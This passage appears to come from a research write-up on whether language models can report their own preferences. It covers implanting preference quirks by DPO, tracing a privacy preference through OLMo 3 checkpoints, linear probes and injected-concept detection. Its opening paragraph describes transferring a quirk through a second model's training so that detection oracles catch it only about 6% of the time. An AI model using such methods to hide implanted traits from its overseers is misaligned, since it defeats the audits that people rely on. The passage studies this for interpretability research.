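An easier option is to train a clean model on the ordinary answers of a model that already has the quirk. When the first model had learned the quirk by DPO, the oracles identified it in the second only about 6% of the time. This makes the implanted quirk less conspicuous, but it is still the last thing the second model learned. It also weakens the link between the second model's preferences and any weights the researchers chose, because the second model learns only what shows in the first one's answers.

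### Tracing a native preference to its source

Researchers can study a preference that nobody implanted and still learn something about its cause if the model's training data and checkpoints (copies saved during training) are public. OLMo 3 is a good candidate because its weights are public for every stage of training and its largest version has 32 billion parameters.

Researchers would offer the same software choices to each checkpoint to find the stage where a preference for privacy appears. Then they would search that stage's data for examples that could have produced the preference, remove or reverse them, and repeat the stage. If the original model favours privacy and the retrained one doesn't, the models' self-reports should differ in the same way. Shenoy and colleagues also tested behaviours that were already in their starting model, but had to use narrow implants.

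*Value Drifts* (2025) suggests looking first at supervised fine-tuning. It followed Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through post-training and found that supervised fine-tuning generally set their values, while later preference optimisation rarely changed them. Many research groups can afford to repeat supervised fine-tuning but not pretraining. A preference learned in pretraining may also depend on so many documents that no one could remove them all.

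Checkpoints also differ in how well they can report anything. Rubin and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from OLMo 3's activations. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. The information was easily readable from the activations long before the model could report it, much as Qwen3-32B could act on its new preferences before it could describe them.

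However, a readable signal is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the probe found the sentence 37.2% of the time even in a network with random weights, compared with 11% expected from guessing. The experiment also used artificial disturbances, which may not behave like preferences.

Post-training can change how well a model reports on itself. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, OLMo-3.1-32B was tested on noticing injected concepts. After supervised fine-tuning, its false alarm rate was 11.5 percentage points higher than its correct detection rate. After DPO, its correct detection rate was 9.8 points higher than its false alarm rate. So if a model describes its preference for privacy better at a later checkpoint, it may have become better at answering questions about itself in general. Researchers could check by implanting the same small preference in a copy of each checkpoint.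 If reports of the implanted preference improve as much as reports of the privacy preference, the improvement is probably general.

Even if researchers successfully traced which examples strengthened the preference for privacy, they would still have to estimate its weight from the model's choices. A grounding test could partly make up for the lack of a known weight. Atkinson and colleagues point out that their method checks whether a report and a behaviour share a cause without judging whether the report is true. The method needs an adapter, but the difference in parameters between the original model and the retrained one might stand in for it.
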